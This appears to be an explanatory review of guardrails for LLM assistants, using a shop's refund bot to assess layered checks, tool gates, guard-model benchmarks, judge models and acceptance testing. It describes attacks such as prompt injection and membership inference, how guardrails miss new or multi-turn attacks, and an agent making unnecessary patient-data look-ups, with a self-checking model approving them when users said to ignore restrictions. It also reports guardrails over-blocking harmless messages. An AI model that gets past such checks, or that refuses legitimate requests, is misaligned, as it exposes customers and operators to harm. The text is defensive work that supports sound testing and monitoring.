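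Adversarial training uses the same procedure with different examples. The developer collects inputs that make the model fail, pairs each with the correct response and trains on them, hoping that the model will also handle similar inputs. The survey's main table cites two works from 2020 for this method, one of them from a computer-vision conference, which is weak evidence for a claim about language models.

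Differential privacy limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the result. Let M be a training procedure that includes random choices, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 1% chance when one customer's chat transcript is left out of the training data can have at most about a 2.7% chance when it is included. To do this, the training program typically caps how far each record can move the parameters and then adds random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

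The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each transcript is one record and a customer has ten of them, the factor for that customer rises from e to e^10, about 22,000, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Differential privacy in training also doesn't protect an order record that the software puts in the prompt.

An API customer can build the first two layers in its own software but has little access to the third. Some providers let customers upload examples for fine-tuning, but the provider still controls the original training and usually the training method, so customers generally can't add differential privacy themselves. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can do much more if it has the staff and hardware.

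### The survey's table of remedies

The survey's main table matches five risks with remedies at each layer. In compact form:

| Risk | Gatekeeper | Knowledge anchor | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response reliability | Examples in the prompt; instruction tuning | Close matches only; checking and correcting what the search finds | Fine-tuning for the task; specialist models |
| Hallucination | Self-consistency checks | Knowledge graphs (stored facts and their links) | Fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples |
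| Bias | Balancing examples; checking the response | Balanced documents | Fine-tuning on balanced synthetic data |
| Protection from adversaries | "Prompt injection"; "membership inference attack"; hardened system prompts | Closer matches | Adversarial fine-tuning |
| "Unknowability" | Checking against outside facts; a "master model" | None | Fine-tuning on counterexamples |

Of the survey's nine risks, only bias and hallucination appear by name in the table. It has no row for poisoning, privacy, non-reproducibility or agents' actions. "Unknowability" is listed without a definition, and could mean either that a question has no knowable answer or that the model is opaque. Instruction tuning is a form of training, so it belongs in the parametric column.

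Two of the entries under protection from adversaries are names of attacks. One is membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The table omits differential privacy, a standard defence against this attack.

For prompt injection, the table cites *Prompt Injection* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way to store a fixed prompt in a model's parameters. The method is meant to save computation, not to defend against anything, and it can be up to 280 times more efficient with long prompts.

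Other citations also fit poorly. The source for hardened system prompts is, judging by its title, a study of social roles such as "a helpful assistant". A self-consistency check compares a model's answers to the same question asked several times. Two of the three works cited for it concern language models, but the third is Prescott Lecky's 1945 book *Self-consistency; a theory of personality*. The table is usable as a list of ideas to look up, but readers should check each source before relying on it.

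### Adding one check to another

Layering works best when the safeguards fail on different inputs. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach two checks, and each check misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the first check lets through 100 attacks and the second misses 10% of those, so 10 succeed. If both checks miss the same 100 attacks, all 100 succeed and the second check adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, 55 succeed.

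Checks often share weaknesses in practice. The retrieved passages in She and colleagues' experiment disrupted all five guardrail models to some degree, so running two of them on the same text might help less than you would expect from their separate error rates.

False alarms also add up. If each of two checks wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate messages, independently of the other, together they block 9.75%. A second check helps most when it works differently from the first or uses different information.

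### A gate between the model and its tools

The survey mentions access controls and human overrides, but none of its three layers covers the point between the model and the tool, where the most useful safeguard on a refund tool belongs. When the model generates a request to refund €80 for order 4417, ordinary software can intervene there before any money moves.

The software can check that the logged-in customer placed the order, that the shop hasn't already refunded it, and that the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid. It can approve refunds up to €50 and send larger ones to staff, so a person would decide whether to refund this lamp. It also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds, because twenty refunds of €50 cost as much as one of €1,000. Even a persuasive message can't change these limits, because the model doesn't control them.

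*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives criteria for deciding which rules belong here. A rule suits automatic enforcement if it is precise, the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, and a mistake would be hard to undo. In Koch's example, an agent that buys supplies may order only from approved vendors and needs human approval above €5,000. Koch leaves fairness in ranking suppliers to audits and human review because it is too open-ended for such a rule. The shop's tests for bias by name or dialect belong there too. Koch's paper is a design proposal and reports no experiment.

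Lee and colleagues did test gates of this kind in their study of medical agents. They took 5,188 requests by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to look up patient identifiers. The task required the look-up in 3,832 cases and didn't in 1,356. Three gates judged every request before the tool ran:

| Gate | Unnecessary requests allowed | Required requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The same model checks itself | 0.885% (12) | 1.253% (48) |
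| A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, checks | 0% | 0.574% (22) |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

These are best-case results. The researchers gave both models the criterion they had used to label the requests, and the rule couldn't be wrong because it used the labels themselves. All 12 of the self-check's wrong approvals came from one type of request, in which the user told the agent to ignore its restrictions. An attacker can repeat errors that cluster like this.

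Lee and colleagues conclude that a rule is enough when the software knows the type of task, and that a model is necessary only when the software has to infer the purpose from free text. For the shop, rules can determine who placed the order and how much it cost, but a model or a member of staff has to judge whether the lamp really arrived cracked.

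## Choosing, testing and paying for guardrails

The shop doesn't have to write every check itself. The survey covers three open-source tools, NeMo Guardrails, Llama Guard and Guardrails AI, and their jobs are different enough that a deployer could reasonably run all three on the same message.

### The three tools

NeMo Guardrails, from the chip maker NVIDIA, controls the course of a conversation. Developers write its rules in Colang, which NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* describes as an event-driven language. Each rule sets what happens after an event, such as a customer's message. The shop could list a few ways of asking for a refund, then write a flow in which the assistant asks for the order number, then a photograph, before looking up the order. When a message arrives, the software finds the listed examples closest to it and has an LLM name the customer's intention. If a flow covers that intention,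 the flow determines the next step; otherwise the LLM chooses one. Developers can add further checks on the message, the retrieved documents and the reply.

This suits procedures with a fixed order, but one message can trigger several model calls, which is why Ayyamperumal and Ge complain about cost. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the tool can now run checks in parallel and reuse earlier results for identical inputs. The newer notes for version 0.24 say that it also logs the tokens and time each request uses. None of these features caps the cost. NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still labels that version of the language a beta.

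Llama Guard only classifies messages. The shop's software gives it a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. To classify a reply, it also needs the customer's message, since "Yes, that's fine" could answer almost anything. Meta released the current version, Llama Guard 4, in April 2025. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, works best in English and comes with 14 categories, including violent crime, privacy and specialised financial, medical or legal advice.

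None of the 14 categories covers a refund to the wrong person. A deployer can rewrite the categories, but should test any rule that Meta didn't train the model on. It is also unclear how long Meta will maintain this line of models, since *Life After Llama* reports that the company has moved from its open-weight Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark.

Guardrails AI checks whether output meets a specification. The shop might specify that every refund request contains an order number, an amount in euros and one of five permitted reasons. If the model leaves out the reason, the software can return the output with a description of the error and have the model try again, which requires another call. This works well for missing fields and invalid formats. It won't catch a refund of €800 for an €80 lamp unless someone writes a check that looks up the price, so the shop still needs the gate in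 front of the refund tool.

Guardrails AI, the company behind the tool, scheduled its hosted checking servers to close in August 2026, leaving users to run those checks themselves. It also moved its ready-made checks to PyPI, the standard public library of Python packages. In September, Harvey (2026), a company that makes AI agents for legal work, announced that it had bought Guardrails AI and would absorb its team. Harvey puts the tool's downloads at more than 250,000 a month, but its announcement contains no plan for maintaining the open-source version. Anyone who adopts the tool now should be ready to maintain their own copy.

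Google, IBM, Alibaba, NVIDIA and the research institute Allen AI have released classifiers that do much the same job as Llama Guard. According to SecurityWeek, Meta released Llama Guard 4 alongside LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models and looks for prompt injection and risky plug-in interactions.

### Fixed rules and free replies

Ayyamperumal and Ge name five difficulties for deployers deciding how to use these tools: balancing flexibility with stability, emergent complexity, unclear goals and metrics, testability, and cost. They warn that rigid guardrails waste a model's abilities while loose ones leave the system exposed, and they leave the right balance to continuing discussion in the industry.

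A shop can decide this for each action by asking how much harm one mistake would do. Refund limits and identity checks should never vary, so they stay in the gate. The order of questions in a damage claim can follow a Colang flow. The model can handle advice on which sofa suits a small room.

The survey uses the term "emergent complexity" for the way developers add prompts, fallbacks and checks around an unpredictable model until nobody can evaluate the whole system. Four checks that can each pass, block or crash have 81 possible combinations of outcomes. Crashes are easy to forget, and NVIDIA's notes for version 0.24 of NeMo Guardrails list two fixes for failures that were counted as passes. Its newer engine had passed some safety verdicts it couldn't read, and its checking service could report a pass when the requested check couldn't run. The shop should therefore switch off each check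 in turn during testing and confirm that refunds stop.

### Why similarity is a poor measure of correctness

Ayyamperumal and Ge give cosine similarity as an example of an unclear metric. They call it "very foggy" and by far the most popular way to validate a model's responses, but they cite no source for either claim.

A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose the correct answer is "The shop accepts returns of opened lamps" and the assistant writes "The shop never accepts returns of opened lamps". The simplest kind of embedding counts how often each word occurs. The sentences have seven and eight different words, and share seven, so their similarity is

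7 / (√7 × √8) ≈ 0.94

A correct paraphrase, "Yes, you can send it back", shares no words with the reference and scores 0. A threshold of 0.8 would reject this reply and pass the wrong answer. Trained embeddings are much better at recognising the paraphrase, but they can still place a sentence close to its negation because both are about the same subject.

The shop can measure most of the assistant's work more directly. Staff can label 200 past claims as valid or invalid and count how many the assistant decides correctly. For policy questions, they can check whether the reply contains the right number of days. Many developers use a judge model for the rest, such as tone and completeness.

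### Small judges against large ones

Ayyamperumal and Ge write, without citing evidence, that smaller, specialised judges "perform much better" than models with trillions of parameters at evaluating responses. They cite a study of such judges elsewhere, on checking responses for bias, but its results mostly support the opposite conclusion.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, compared four fine-tuned judges of 7 to 13 billion parameters with GPT-4, then a leading model. The small judges did well on tests built by their own developers. JudgeLM-7B agreed with the reference labels on its test 82.4% of the time, against 84.2% for GPT-4, and Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its test. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for both tests, so they partly measured how well a small model had learned to imitate GPT-4.

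The small judges did worse on unfamiliar tasks. On conversations of several turns, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, against 66.9% for GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues paired a correct answer with a wrong one that was more fluent or longer, the small judges chose correctly in 17% to 47% of cases, worse than guessing, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Rewriting the instructions to ask about one quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to the two small judges tested that way. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task.

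They also had a small judge handle every case and GPT-4 re-examine those where the small judge's probabilities showed low confidence. This matched GPT-4's accuracy for half the API cost.

Those models are now old, and newer specialised ones do better on the tasks they were built for. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples derived from the written policies of eight fields, including finance, law and education. It scored each guardrail by F1, which is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. IBM's Granite Guardian, with three billion parameters, beat a guardrail built on the much larger GPT-4o in nine of the 12 groups of examples. In education it scored 80.0 against 62.9. It lost in the three groups from social media, where the language is less formal. The comparison supports using small classifiers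 for well-defined policy checks, but it doesn't rank them against today's strongest judges, because GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026.

A large judge isn't necessarily consistent either. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model score answers from 1 to 5 and also choose between them in pairs. The two methods conflicted in 23.3% of cases. Some of the conflicts come from the coarse scale, since two answers can both get a 4 even when one is better. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, cut the conflicts to 14.9%. With this averaging, a judge that gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 would report 4.4.

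A shop might use a small classifier to check whether a reply contains an address, and a stronger model to assess whether the assistant handled a complaint well. In both cases, staff should label a sample by hand and check how often the classifier's or model's labels match theirs.

### How guard models do on new prompts

The fourth difficulty is testing. Ayyamperumal and Ge note that developers often don't control the model they build on and struggle to tell whether it is getting better or worse. Published scores help less than a buyer might hope.

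Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models once each on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, and 145 were new. The table shows five of the ten models:

| Guard model | Safe prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
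| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but also the largest drop on the new prompts. Young suggests that it may have learned the patterns of public tests, or even trained on them, but can't separate these explanations from a difference in difficulty. The new prompts were certainly harder to classify because they rely on plausible professional settings. One of Young's examples, a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, could come from an honest employee, so some of the "misses" may be reasonable decisions. The new prompts are all in English, and because there are only 145 of them, each score on them has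 a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. That would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which lost only 6.5 points but was right on only about half the prompts, whether or not they were new. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because about 65% of the test prompts were harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 65%, higher than seven of the ten models, but it would be useless to a shop because it would block every legitimate request.

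Two of the models sometimes wrote a substantive answer instead of a verdict. NVIDIA's guard model did so in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The software around a guard model should proceed only if the model returns a clear "safe".

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose judging guardrails together on security (how many attacks succeed), efficiency (how much delay and graphics memory the guardrail adds) and utility (how many harmless messages it blocks). They tested 13 guardrail configurations on an open model, Llama-3-8B, using nine sets of attacks. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded on average. The best guardrail, which reasons step by step before giving its verdict, reduced this to 13.5%, and the worst raised it to 30.3%. Most configurations still let through more than 90% of attacks from one method that adapts over several turns. Llama-3-8B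 is old, so these rates don't apply to a current assistant, though the trade-offs probably do.

The guardrail with the best security came last in the combined ranking because it was slow and used a lot of memory. That ranking weights five measures equally, but memory hardly matters to a shop that pays a host to run its filter. Without the memory score, Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, drops from first to fourth, and a version of WildGuard that checks replies takes first place, up from fourth. The shop should choose its own weights before looking at any ranking.

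### False alarms, delay and price

Whether a filter's error rates are acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are attacks, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest messages | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

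Only 900 of the 2,880 alarms, or 31%, are for real attacks. If attacks make up 0.1% of messages instead of 1%, that share falls to about 4%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would help far more than catching the last few attacks. With attacks at 1% of messages, it would raise the share to 82%.

The assumed 2% is not pessimistic, since the strictest guardrail in tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues blocked 8.3% of ordinary questions. For harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, the highest rate was 22.1%. A furniture shop gets such messages, for example when a customer asks how to kill woodworm or writes that a shelf nearly killed the cat.

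Small guard models no longer fit Ayyamperumal and Ge's description of judge models as "prohibitively costly" in both money and time. DeepInfra lists *Llama-Guard-4-12B* at $0.18 per million tokens, so a check that uses 1,000 tokens, most of them for the list of categories, would cost $0.00018. Checking both the message and the reply for all 100,000 messages would cost $36. A judge at 50 times the price per token would cost $1,800, which is a reason to send it only the uncertain cases, as Huang and colleagues did.

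Staff time can easily cost more than the model. Reviewing the 2,880 alarms at two minutes each would take 96 hours. Blocking the messages automatically would save that time, but it would also block 1,980 honest customers.

Most of the guardrails that Wang, Ji and colleagues tested added no more than about half a second of delay. Checking the reply takes longer than checking the message, because the check has to wait for the assistant to finish. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes a way to hide the delay of the message check by running it while the assistant writes the reply. If the check takes 0.4 seconds and the reply takes two, the customer waits two seconds instead of 2.4. When the check finds a problem, the software discards the reply, and the shop still pays for the text already generated. If the assistant can issue refunds, the software must hold any refund until the check has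 finished, because the money is harder to recover once sent.

### An acceptance test for the assistant

The shop should write its test and set its pass marks before it chooses a tool. A reasonable first version would have 300 honest messages, 100 attempts to get undeserved refunds or other people's data, and 200 past claims with known correct decisions. The honest messages should include angry, confused and alarming ones. Staff should write new messages or adapt them from the shop's own conversations with the personal details removed, since Young's results show that a score on public prompts may mean little. The shop should hide a third of the set from whoever adjusts the filter until the end. Simulated customers, such as those from Guardrails AI's testing product Snowglobe, can supply more messages but may not write like the shop's real customers.

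The test should run on the whole system, including retrieval, filters and the refund gate, and should report the two kinds of error separately. For the filter, these are missed attacks and blocked honest messages; for the refund decision, they are wrong payments and refusals of valid claims. A combined total would not distinguish a filter that blocks everyone from one that blocks nobody.

Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If the filter wrongly blocks six of the 300 honest messages, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%. Over 100,000 honest messages, that range means roughly 700 to 4,300 wrongly blocked messages. Even no failures in 300 trials would show only that the true rate is probably below 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in 20.

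Each prompt should run five times, because answers vary between runs. For wrong payments and leaked orders, a prompt should count as failed if any of its five runs fails, since a dishonest customer can also try five times. The repeats show how consistent the assistant is, but 60 prompts run five times each still cover only 60 situations.

The pass marks are a business decision. The shop might require that no test run produces a refund above its limit, that at most 1% of honest messages are blocked, and that at least 95% of past claims are decided correctly. It could then launch with staff approving refunds, and let the assistant pay small ones once a few weeks of real decisions agree with the test results.

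The shop should rerun the whole test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or the way it retrieves documents. Even a better model can break a guardrail, for instance by wording its output in a way that a check no longer recognises. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so the shop should fix the version where the provider allows it and otherwise run a smaller set of prompts every week. Each full retest needs some new prompts as well as the old ones, because several rounds of adjustment will have fitted the guardrails to the old ones, much as Qwen3Guard may already have been exposed to the public prompts.
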